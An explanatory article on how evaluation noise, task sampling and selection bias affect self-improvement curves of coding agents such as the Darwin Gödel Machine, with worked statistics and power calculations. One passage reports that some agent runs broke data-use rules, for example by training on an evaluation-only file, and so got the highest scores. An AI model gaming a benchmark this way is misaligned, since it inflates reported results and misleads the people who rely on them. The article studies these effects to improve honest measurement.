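# How much few, short and noisy self-improvement runs can show

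## What is a self-improvement curve and how is it measured?

A self-improvement curve is a graph of an AI system's benchmark scores as the system repeatedly modifies itself. The best-known recent examples come from coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model, called the base model, to read, write and run code. The scaffold (some papers call it the harness) is everything around the base model: the prompts, the tools, and the code that controls the model's input and the number of retries. In the experiments below, "self-improvement" means that the agent rewrites its scaffold while the base model stays fixed. A search run is one complete experiment, from the first agent to the last modification, and each round of modification is an iteration.

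The idea of self-improving programs is older than language models. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a real agent, so current systems make the change, run the new agent on some programming tasks, and look at the score. This makes self-improvement practical, but unlike a valid proof, a score on 50 or 200 tasks is only an estimate and can be far off.

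### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark and borrowed the rest of the design from evolution. The paper appeared in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading venue for machine-learning research. The system (DGM) starts from a deliberately simple agent with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views files or overwrites them whole. DGM then runs for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent.

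An iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive, the store of earlier agent versions. DGM draws the parent at random, with weights that favour agents with high scores and few children:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score as a fraction, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. A childless agent that scored 50% has a weight of 0.5, and one that scored 20% has a weight of about 0.047, so DGM is roughly ten times as likely to pick the higher-scoring agent. Once that agent has nine such children, its weight drops to 0.05, and DGM is nearly as likely to pick the other one. Because α is the measured score, an agent that scored well by luck will also tend to have more children. Noise therefore affects the direction of the search as well as the look of the graph.

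Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the parent's attempted fix, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. o1 is prompted to propose one general improvement, worded like a feature request to a software team. The parent then carries out that request on its own code to produce the child. On the path to the best SWE-bench agent, one change let the agent view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file, and another made it try again whenever its fix was empty or touched only test files.

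The agent has no access to the private tests while it solves a task, but o1 does when it suggests a change. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of hard-coded answers. Even so, the benchmark tasks influence the search through both o1's diagnosis and the score.

Finally, DGM scores the child. It discards children that fail to compile or can no longer edit code, and adds the rest to the archive, even those that score below their parents. On SWE-bench, DGM kept 51.3% of children.

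### The scoring stages

DGM used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, all screened by human reviewers. The agent receives a project and a problem description and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Polyglot covers six programming languages, and most of its tasks require a solution in a single file. For Polyglot, DGM reported pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent solves in a single attempt, whereas the public leaderboard allows a second attempt after test feedback.

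Sixty SWE-bench tasks cost about $350 per agent, against $5 for sixty Polyglot tasks. To save money, DGM spends more tasks on the agents that look promising:

| Stage | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 tasks for every new agent | 10 tasks for every new agent |
| 2 | 50 more tasks if the agent can still edit code | 50 tasks if the agent solved over 40% of the first 10 |
| 3 | 140 more tasks, 200 in all, if the agent solved over 40% of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two | No third stage |

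The 40% bar on SWE-bench is a rule of thumb, chosen after preliminary runs turned out to be noisy. On Polyglot an agent must exceed the same percentage on just ten tasks, so it needs five successes to go on. An agent with a one-in-three chance on each task would manage that about one time in five.

Because of the staging, the points on the SWE-bench curve are also not all based on the same tasks. Of the first 60 tasks, 35 come from the web framework Django and 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx. Of the other 140, 118 come from Django and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. When an agent moves from 60 tasks to 200, the share of Sphinx tasks falls from 42% to 12.5%, which alone can change the agent's score.

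### What the curve plots

Over 80 iterations, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.0% to 38.0% (7 to 19 tasks solved) on the 50-task Polyglot subset. The gain on the full Polyglot benchmark was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench search run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Zhang and colleagues drew three lines in their progress plot for SWE-bench, each measuring something different. The most eye-catching is the best-so-far curve, which shows the highest score that any agent in the archive has reached by each iteration. This curve cannot go down, and a lucky score that sets a new high raises it permanently, so it would tend to climb somewhat even if every agent had the same true ability.

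A lighter line shows the average score of all agents that can still edit code. One lucky result can't move this average far, so it is a useful check on the best-so-far curve. Like that curve, though, it isn't a neutral measure of progress, because DGM selects high-scoring parents more often and the average depends on which families it has expanded.

The dark line traces the ancestry of the final best agent back to the starting agent. It falls twice, at iterations 4 and 56, where a child scored below its parent but later had better descendants. The paper presents these dips as evidence for keeping weaker agents in the archive. That may well be right, but some dips would also appear if the parent's score was high by luck or the child's was low by luck. The line can be drawn only after the winner is known.

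### Two related systems

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a greedier system, SICA, in which the best agent so far always makes the next modification. SICA ranks agents by benchmark score (half the weight), cost and speed (a quarter each), with a penalty for tasks that run past five minutes. The main search run lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. On a fixed random subset of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 17% to a peak of 53% at iteration 14, and the last agent scored 51%. One pass over 50 tasks can give only even percentages, so these figures must involve some averaging, partial credit or missing tasks. The paper reports the score at every iteration, and it fluctuated widely: 38% at iteration 4, 27% at iteration 8, 47% at iteration 9 and 27% again at iteration 13. The paper also acknowledges that the five-minute limit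 may have lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from cheaper and faster work. Part of the rise may therefore come from the agent learning to finish in time.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak correlation between an agent's score and how well its descendants do, although the earlier DGM and SICA treat a high score as a sign of good descendants. The system it introduces, HGM, instead picks parents by how well their descendants have done. HGM also separates modification from testing. At each step it either creates a new agent or tries an existing one on one more task, so its budget is a number of task attempts rather than iterations. In a comparison on DGM's first 60 SWE-bench tasks, each system had 800 attempts and started from the same agent, which scored 40%. HGM reached 56.7% (34 tasks), DGM 53.3% (32) and SICA 50.0%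 (30), and SICA hit repeated errors after 360 attempts. A longer HGM run, with 8,000 attempts on all 500 tasks, went from 53.2% to 61.4%.

### Three sources of randomness

Whether a gap of two tasks is meaningful depends on how much the results would vary if someone repeated the experiment. They could vary for three separate reasons.

Evaluation noise is the change in score when the same agent repeats the same tasks. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. For example, an agent might always solve 20 of 50 tasks, never solve another 20, and solve each of the remaining ten half the time. Its average score would be 50%. The same agent would score between 48% and 52% in about two evaluation runs out of three, but in about one run out of nine it would score 44% or lower, or 56% or higher.

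Task-sampling error comes from using a sample of tasks to represent all the tasks one cares about. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, Meta, 2025) gives an example without evaluation noise. Two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and each model gives the same answers every time. One gets 50 right and the other 52. This difference is not reliable evidence that the second model is better, because the number of correct answers would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another.

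This error is easy to overlook in a curve. Wang points out about training curves that scoring the same questions repeatedly never reveals it. The same is true of a self-improvement curve. If the chosen tasks happen to suit the agent, every point is too high, but the curve can still look smooth. The error affects a comparison between two agents less when both find the same tasks easy, because part of it cancels.

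Statisticians express the size of such errors as a standard error. This is the standard deviation that a score would show over many repetitions of the measurement, here with fresh tasks and fresh answers each time. For a benchmark with one pass-or-fail attempt per task, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of tasks. For the imaginary agent above, with p = 0.5 and n = 50, the result is 7.1 percentage points. Miller also shows that the variance, the square of the standard error, is the sum of a part due to the choice of tasks and a part due to the randomness of the answers. In this example the two parts correspond to standard errors of 6.3 and 3.2 points. Running the agent again and again on the same 50 tasks would average away the 3.2 and leave the 6.3 untouched. Other mixes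 of easy and hard tasks would give a different split.

A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Across many repeated experiments, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. DGM's 50.0% on 200 SWE-bench tasks has an interval of about 43% to 57%. Its 38.0% on 50 Polyglot tasks has an interval of about 25% to 51%, and SICA's 53% has one of about 39% to 67%.

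These intervals probably make the published results look more reliable than they are. The formula treats the tasks as independent random draws, but DGM's 200 SWE-bench tasks come from three projects, and related tasks provide less information than unrelated ones. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The formula also assumes that the agent wasn't chosen for its high score, but each point on a best-so-far curve is the highest-scoring agent found up to then.

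Search variance is the difference in outcome between complete search runs with identical settings. An early idea can improve or harm the rest of a run. Robeyns and colleagues saw this in SICA, where a poor first suggestion, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of later suggestions. Suppose that three search runs end with agents whose true abilities are 50%, 42% and 35%. Testing each agent a thousand times on every task in existence would measure those abilities very precisely, but the spread between the runs would remain. Measuring that spread requires repeating the whole search, because no formula can recover it from the task results of one run. Since a DGM search can cost $22,000, the DGM paper repeats the search only on Polyglot, where it is much cheaper, with three runs.

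## How much does a score vary when the agent stays the same?

Evaluation noise is the simplest of the three sources of randomness to measure. Rerunning the same agent on the same tasks shows how much the score changes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) did this on a large scale with SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*.

The researchers tested three models whose weights are public. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for use in coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one the researchers wrote, and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token (a word or part of a word). Each model ran at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0, where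 it should always pick the most likely token. This gave 12 configurations. The researchers ran each one ten times on all 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 trajectories. A trajectory is the complete record of one agent's attempt at one task.

The table gives the average score over ten runs and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
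|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The gap between the lowest and highest of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, scored 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another. A researcher who ran it once, made a change that had no effect and ran it again could have reported a five-point gain.

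Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the estimate is 1.5 points, the true value could plausibly be between 1.0 and 2.7, so most of the differences between the standard deviations in the table mean little. The figure of 1.5 also does not necessarily apply to other models and benchmarks. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents extend web applications over ten successive requests, the grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, it was about 0.025. Three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation, but a sixfold difference suggests that some models' scores do vary less than others'.

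### Why identical runs end differently

At each step, a coding agent's model writes some reasoning and a command, the computer returns the output, and all of this is added to the text the model reads before its next step. One different token therefore changes the probabilities of everything that follows. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and found that they typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median divergence came at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

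Runs at temperature 0 still split, only later, because the calculation isn't perfectly repeatable. Servers process many requests together and divide the work among processors, which can change the order of operations and therefore how the results are rounded. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

One of the tasks was to change Django's Paginator class, which splits long lists into pages, so that programs can loop over the pages directly. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They diverged at the 94th, where one run started planning to search for the class and the other to look through the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file, whose location it had assumed, while the second searched a whole directory. Both found the code, but the first run inserted the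 new method in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The second run put it in the right place and passed. The example shows that two runs can differ only slightly at the start and still end with opposite results, but it can't prove that the early difference decided the outcome, because the runs kept diverging after the 94th token.

Lowering the temperature is therefore a poor remedy for noise. In this experiment it never reduced the standard deviation, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%, in effect creating a different agent. Miller also gives a theoretical reason for caution. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance becomes 0 or 1, so the answers are no longer random. But the variance between questions triples, and repeating the runs cannot reduce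 that variance.

An agent's benchmark score varies from run to run only because of tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the more of these a benchmark has, the noisier its score. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt at each. With five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so over a third of the tasks had both successes and failures.

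### Fewer tasks, more noise

This can be made exact. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, the variance of its result on that task is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero for a certain success or failure and largest at even odds. Wang shows that when chance acts independently on each task, the standard deviation of the whole score is

evaluation noise = √(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n)

where n is the number of tasks. If a smaller set has the same mix of certain and uncertain tasks, the average stays the same and only n changes. The noise then grows by √(500/n). Starting from 1.5 points on 500 tasks, it is 1.5 × √(500/200) = 2.4 points on 200 tasks, and so on:

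| Tasks | Evaluation noise | Binomial standard error at a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 60 | 4.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 10.6 points | 15.8 points |

These are the sizes of DGM's three scoring stages and of the full benchmark. On ten tasks, one standard deviation is about one task, so an unchanged agent would often gain or lose a task by luck. The figures would be wrong for a set with a different mix of tasks. DGM's first 60 tasks come from only two projects, and if many of them were borderline for the agent, the noise would be higher than 4.3 points.

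The last column gives the standard error from the previous section, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is larger because it also includes task-sampling error. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, the standard error is 2.1 points and the measured evaluation noise is 1.5. Evaluation noise therefore makes up about half of the total variance.

This pattern may be fairly general. Wang found that a simple model, in which most tasks are either very easy or very hard for a given AI, fits the data from many benchmarks. Under this model, evaluation noise makes up exactly half of the total variance, so its standard deviation is 71% of the binomial standard error. For the 12 average scores in the table above, the model predicts standard deviations between 1.2 and 1.5 points. The measured values of 0.7 to 1.8 are consistent with that, since ten runs give only a rough estimate of each. A reader can therefore make a reasonable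 guess at the evaluation noise from just a score and the number of tasks.

Adding the run-to-run spread to the binomial standard error counts evaluation noise twice. Reporting the run-to-run spread as the whole error leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a well-known benchmark for command-line agents, for doing this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of uncertainty for seven recent models, each run five times on 100 new programming tasks.

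### Comparing two agents task by task

Most questions about a self-improvement curve concern a difference, such as whether a child is better than its parent. If both agents attempt the same tasks, a comparison can use the result on each task instead of just the two totals. Suppose that a parent solves 27 of 60 tasks (45%) and its child solves 33 (55%), as follows:

| | Child solves | Child fails |
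|---|---|---|
| Parent solves | 24 | 3 |
| Parent fails | 9 | 24 |

Comparing the totals treats the agents as if each had faced its own random set of tasks. Each score has a standard error of 6.4 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(6.4² + 6.4²) = 9.1 points. The child's 10-point lead is then only 1.1 standard errors.

The paired comparison looks at the difference on each task, which is 0 on 48 tasks, +1 on nine and −1 on three. Its standard error is

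√(((9 + 3)/60 − (6/60)²) / 60) = 5.6 percentage points

so the same lead is now 1.8 standard errors. That is stronger evidence but still not enough by the usual standard, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to +21 points. With so few disagreements, an exact calculation is safer. McNemar's test asks how often a fair coin would split the 12 disagreements at least as unevenly as nine to three, in either direction. The answer is 15% of the time. A split of ten to two would occur only 4% of the time and would pass the conventional 5% threshold.

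Pairing removes the part of the task-sampling error that the agents share. If the 60 tasks happen to be easy, both scores rise and the subtraction cancels the effect. Pairing doesn't remove the error from tasks that affect the agents differently. If a new tool helps with Django and hurts with Sphinx, the size of the lead still depends on the mix of projects. Pairing also leaves all of the evaluation noise, because one agent's lucky attempts are independent of the other's.

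In this example the remaining noise is large. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks implies that pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) averages 0.1125. If the same agent attempted the 60 tasks twice, its two runs would disagree on an average of 2 × 0.1125 × 60 = 13.5 tasks. The parent and child disagree on 12, so the only sign that anything changed is the uneven split of those disagreements. The same calculation applies to the previous section's comparison, in which HGM, DGM and SICA solved 34, 32 and 30 of 60 tasks. If each count comes from one attempt per task, evaluation noise alone gives the difference between two of them a standard deviation of 3.7 tasks, so a second pass could easily reverse the order.

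Real leaderboards have the same problem even with 500 tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared neighbouring entries in the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified. McNemar's test found no significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. The median pair differed by one task in the number solved but disagreed on 61 tasks. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other didn't. The test can detect differences between neighbours, and did so for 14 of 23 pairs on a larger set of 2,294 tasks, where the entries ranged widely in ability.

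Real differences between two agents can only add to the disagreements that chance produces, so if 61 disagreements is typical, the average evaluation noise of such agents can't be much above 1.1 points. The scores of these leading entries probably varied somewhat less from run to run than those of the typical configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

For closely related agents, pairing works best together with repetition. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and tested both on SWE-bench Verified. Without pairing, the difference was indistinguishable from chance. Pairing brought it to 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each task's result over five consecutive training checkpoints brought it to 3.5. Averaging helped this much because, after pairing, the evaluation noise was about six times the remaining task-sampling error. A parent and child that share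 a base model and most of their code may be as similar as these two runs, although a scaffold change could have more uneven effects than a little more training.

A paired comparison requires both agents to face the same task. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists the version of the code, the agent's permissions, the time limit and the scoring among the things that must match. In one of Jarmak's examples, one configuration led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, and a 0.300 advantage on a single task accounted for the whole lead. After three runs of each configuration, the advantage on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero.

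### How many runs does a comparison need?

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, while accepting a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists. For two agents with equal evaluation noise σ and a true difference Δ between their scores, Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula

runs per agent = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

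Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With σ = 1.5 points on the full 500 tasks, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. At the lowest σ they measured, detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs per agent, and at the highest it takes 51.

With the noise figures for smaller task sets, the same formula gives:

| Tasks per run | Runs to detect 2 points | Runs to detect 5 points | Runs to detect 10 points |
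|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| 200 | 23 | 4 | 1 |
| 60 | 74 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 442 | 71 | 18 |

Apart from rounding, the product of tasks and runs is the same throughout each column. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 4,400 task attempts per agent, however they are divided between tasks and runs. At DGM's price of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, that is about $26,000 per agent, more than the entire DGM search run cost. A 10-point difference takes only about 180 attempts, or roughly $1,000. When more tasks are available, spreading the attempts over them is better because it also reduces task-sampling error.

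One run per agent is enough to detect a difference of about 6 points on 500 tasks, 9 on 200 and 17 on 60. DGM's overall rise from 20% to 50% is far above these thresholds, but the effect of a single modification may well be below them, in which case one run per agent will usually not be enough to detect it. Some swings also look too large to be evaluation noise alone. For example, SICA's score on 50 tasks rose from 27% to 47% between iterations 8 and 9. With typical noise, the difference between two runs of the same agent would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so a 20-point jump would be rare, and those two versions probably did differ in ability or speed.

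The formula assumes that σ is known and equal for both agents. In practice, researchers have to estimate σ, and they can't do so from a single run per agent. The formula also assumes that scores from repeated runs follow a normal distribution. Bjarnason and colleagues tested this and found no clear departure from normality in 11 of their 12 configurations, though ten runs would reveal only a large one. Finally, the formula assumes that the agents were chosen in advance. If an agent was picked for its high score, the comparison needs a further correction for selection.

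Most importantly, the formula covers only evaluation noise. After enough runs, one can be confident that an agent is better on these tasks, but not that it is better on others. Miller gives a formula that also includes the error from the choice of tasks. In an example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, and any further improvement would take more questions.

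### Fifty-two identical runs on one task

All of these results come from tasks that an agent either passes or fails. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) instead repeated one task many times and measured how good each solution was. The agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late, and it can run up to 40 experiments to improve the program. The score is the program's AUC on a hidden set of one million flights, which is the probability that the program ranks a random late flight above a random on-time one. The starting program scores 0.7148.

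Three agents were each paired with two models, and each of the six pairings ran 52 times under fixed settings. In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the data-use rules, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. In the other 302 runs, the highest and lowest average scores among the pairings differed by 0.0095, while the standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was typically 0.0107. Chance differences between runs therefore affected a score more than the choice of agent and model did. Very little of this run-to-run variation came from the scoring, which had a standard error of about 0.0005. It came mainly from differences in the quality of the solutions the agents found.

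Comparing two agents on the same model with three runs each would often have given the wrong result. The agent with the lower true average came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible three-run draws. By the power formula above, telling the best agent from the worst would take 39 runs of each on one model and 113 of each on another. Switching to a bigger model in the same family had a larger effect that was easier to detect. It raised the average score by 0.0091, more than seven standard errors, with about 150 runs of each model. With only one run of each, the smaller model would still score higher 28% of the time.

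A pass-or-fail score could have hidden all of this variation. All 302 runs that followed the rules beat the starting program, by between 0.0007 and 0.0547, so a test of whether the agent improved the program would have given 302 passes and shown no noise. The continuous score also exposed the runs that broke the rules. These included the seven highest scores in the study, so anyone who kept only the best result would have kept a rule-breaking run.

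The study covers one task, so it can't show how much agents vary across tasks. The sizes of the effects also depend on the data. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from the following year, only a third of the average gain remained. The variation between runs also shrank, but it was still larger than the differences between pairings.

Other benchmarks give partial credit for a similar reason. Four of the seven models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested fully succeeded in only 1% to 4% of their attempts, which would make them look almost identical. With partial credit, they scored between 32% and 40%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three. But partial credit doesn't measure how often a model completes a task. On *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tests office work in web applications, the best model passed 43.9% of the weighted checks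 but completed only 3.8% of the tasks. One failed attempt earned 80% of the credit even though the agent had entered a bill with the wrong date.

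## How far can a curve rise by luck on a small set of tasks?

Suppose a search run produces 40 agents and none of the modifications makes any difference, so every agent has the same true ability of 40%. Each agent attempts the same 60 tasks once. Their scores will still differ because of evaluation noise, which has a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on 60 tasks if it matches what Bjarnason and colleagues typically measured. The highest score will be about 49% on average, which will look like a nine-point improvement.

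Statisticians call this error selection bias, or the winner's curse. Each score is fair by itself, because good and bad luck are equally likely, but picking the highest score introduces bias because that score is more likely to belong to a lucky agent than to an unlucky one. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, described the same problem in business, where managers who choose the option with the highest estimated value are disappointed on average. EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry quotes their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average.

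### The size of the bias

The same calculation works for any number of agents. Measure each score in standard deviations above the true ability, and assume that the noise follows a normal distribution. A single score then falls below x with probability Φ(x), the standard normal distribution function. The highest of N scores falls below x only if all N do, and for independent scores the probability of that is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times. The average of the highest score, κ, follows from this:

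κ = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

selection bias = κ × evaluation noise

Here φ is the normal density, and the integral runs over all x. It has no simple solution for large N, but a computer can evaluate it easily. For N = 3 it gives Smith and Winkler's 0.85, and for N = 40 it gives 2.16, so the bias is 2.16 × 4.3 = 9.3 points. A common shortcut, √(2 ln N), would give 2.72 and a bias of 11.7 points. Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this shortcut is accurate only for very large N.

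Only errors that differ between agents matter here. If the 60 tasks happen to be easy, every score rises and the ranking stays the same, so the winner gains no advantage. Hu and Tang's model therefore separates the error that all candidates share from the error specific to each one. The specific error includes evaluation noise and the luck of facing tasks that suit one agent better than another of equal overall ability. The 4.3 points don't include this luck, so in this respect 9.3 points is an underestimate.

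### A rising curve without any improvement

The table shows the expected course of a best-so-far curve when all the agents are equally able and each attempts the same 60 tasks.

| Agents scored | Expected best score above the true ability | Expected number of new highs after the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 |
| 10 | 6.6 points | 1.9 |
| 20 | 8.0 points | 2.6 |
| 40 | 9.3 points | 3.3 |
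| 80 | 10.4 points | 4.0 |

Most of the rise comes early, with 6.6 points from the first ten agents and only 3.8 from the next 70. The last column assumes that the agents are equally able. Each of the first ten is then equally likely to have the highest score of the ten, so the tenth sets a new high with probability 1/10. Likewise, the fortieth does so with probability 1/40. Ties make new highs slightly rarer in practice. The best of 80 scores also has an even chance of being among the first 40, in which case the curve is flat for the second half of the run.

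The result looks like rapid early progress followed by diminishing returns. A search that finds real improvements and then stops finding them would produce the same shape, so the shape is poor evidence that anything improved. It is equally poor evidence that improvement has stopped, which a later section discusses. The height of the rise is more informative. In about two thirds of runs with 40 equally able agents, the best score would be between 7 and 11 points above the agents' true score, so a much larger rise needs another explanation.

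### When some agents really are better

Luck raises the best score most when the agents are equally able. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in their simulations but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, since an agent that is far better than the rest doesn't need luck to win.

When agents differ in ability, "the bias" can mean more than one thing. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, distinguishes between how far the winner's estimated value is from its own true value and how far it is from the true value of the best option. The two can differ because the highest-scoring agent may not be the best one. The first is usually more relevant to someone reading a self-improvement curve, since researchers report the winning agent.

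Hu and Tang give a formula for this case. If true abilities are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the agent-specific noise has standard deviation e, then the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences is

h² = s² / (s² + e²)

On average, a share h² of the winner's lead over the mean score is real, and the rest is luck. Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of a prize parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. For 40 agents and noise of 4.3 points:

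| Standard deviation of true ability | Winner's expected lead over the mean | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.3 points | 0 | 9.3 points |
| 4.3 points | 13.1 points | 6.6 points | 6.6 points |
| 8.6 points | 20.8 points | 16.6 points | 4.2 points |

Hu and Tang also measured the bias in practice. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed selection set. A separate set of 600 questions, not used for selection, gave a good estimate of true accuracy.

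The final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on the separate questions when the selection set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. In the customer-request task, the average score on 16 questions rose by 12.5 points, almost entirely through luck, since the separate accuracy changed by −0.6, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The formula was reasonably accurate where its assumptions held. It applies only to changes accepted in the first round, before any earlier choice has used the selection set. Across 72 such changes, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, and the actual figure was 9.1. With 64 questions, it predicted 3.8 and the actual figure was 3.2. Predictions for single settings were off by several points. The experiments tested instructions rather than coding agents, which behave more randomly from one attempt to the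 next. Under Hu and Tang's model, the bias would be larger for coding agents if the spread of abilities is the same.

### How much of DGM's SWE-bench gain could be luck?

The example with 40 agents is close to the real Darwin Gödel Machine run. About 41 of its 80 children could still edit code and so went on to the 60-task stage. If they had all been equally able, the highest score on those tasks would have been about 9 points too high.

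DGM reduced this bias by giving the leading agents 140 more tasks. Results on the new tasks are fair, because they played no part in the agent's promotion. But DGM's final score is the total over all 200 tasks, and the original 60 are still in it. The expected bias is therefore

(60/200) × 9.3 + (140/200) × 0 = 2.8 points

so 30% of it remains. Choosing the best of several leaders by their 200-task scores then adds new bias. If five equally able leaders reached that stage, the final winner's score would be four to five points too high in total. Even if all 40 agents had attempted all 200 tasks, the best score would exceed the truth by only about 5 points.

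Luck can't explain most of DGM's reported gain of 30 points, from 20.0% to 50.0%. The gain is more than 12 times the noise on 200 tasks, which is about 2.4 points. Even on 60 tasks, a 30-point rise would be seven standard deviations, and a search would need hundreds of billions of equally able agents before one was likely to rise that much by luck. A reasonable correction for selection would lower the gain by a few points, to about 25.

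Zhang and colleagues also tested the starting agent and the best agent on the 200 tasks with two other base models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent scored 19.0% and the best agent 59.5%. With o3-mini, they scored 23.0% and 33.0%. These were new attempts, so luck in the original ones could not carry over. The best agent's scaffold was therefore better than the starting one on these tasks, but the size of the gain depends on the base model, and we can't tell from these scores how inflated the original 50.0% was.

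Smaller steps in the curve are less reliable evidence of improvement. An agent must score above 40% on 60 tasks to receive the other 140, so the extra tasks don't correct the part of the curve between 20% and 40%. In one of the paper's comparison runs, DGM had no archive and always modified its latest working agent. Its score rose from 20.0% to only 23.0%, a gain that could come from picking the best of a few equally able agents.

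### The smaller gain on the full Polyglot benchmark

On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues scored the starting agent and the best agent on the full benchmark as well as on the 50-task subset:

| | 50-task subset | Full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent | 38.0% | 30.7% |
| Gain | 24.0 points | 16.5 points |

The starting agent did equally well on the subset and the full benchmark, so the subset wasn't unusually easy for it. The best agent scored 7.3 points lower on the full benchmark than on the subset, which made its gain over the starting agent almost a third smaller.

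The full benchmark's 225 tasks include the 50 in the subset, so the gain on the other 175 may be smaller than the gain on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark percentages correspond to 32 and 69 solved tasks. If those totals include the original 7 and 19 successes on the subset, the agents solved 25 and 50 of the other 175 tasks, or 14.3% and 28.6%. The gain on those tasks would then be 14.3 points, compared with 24.0 on the subset.

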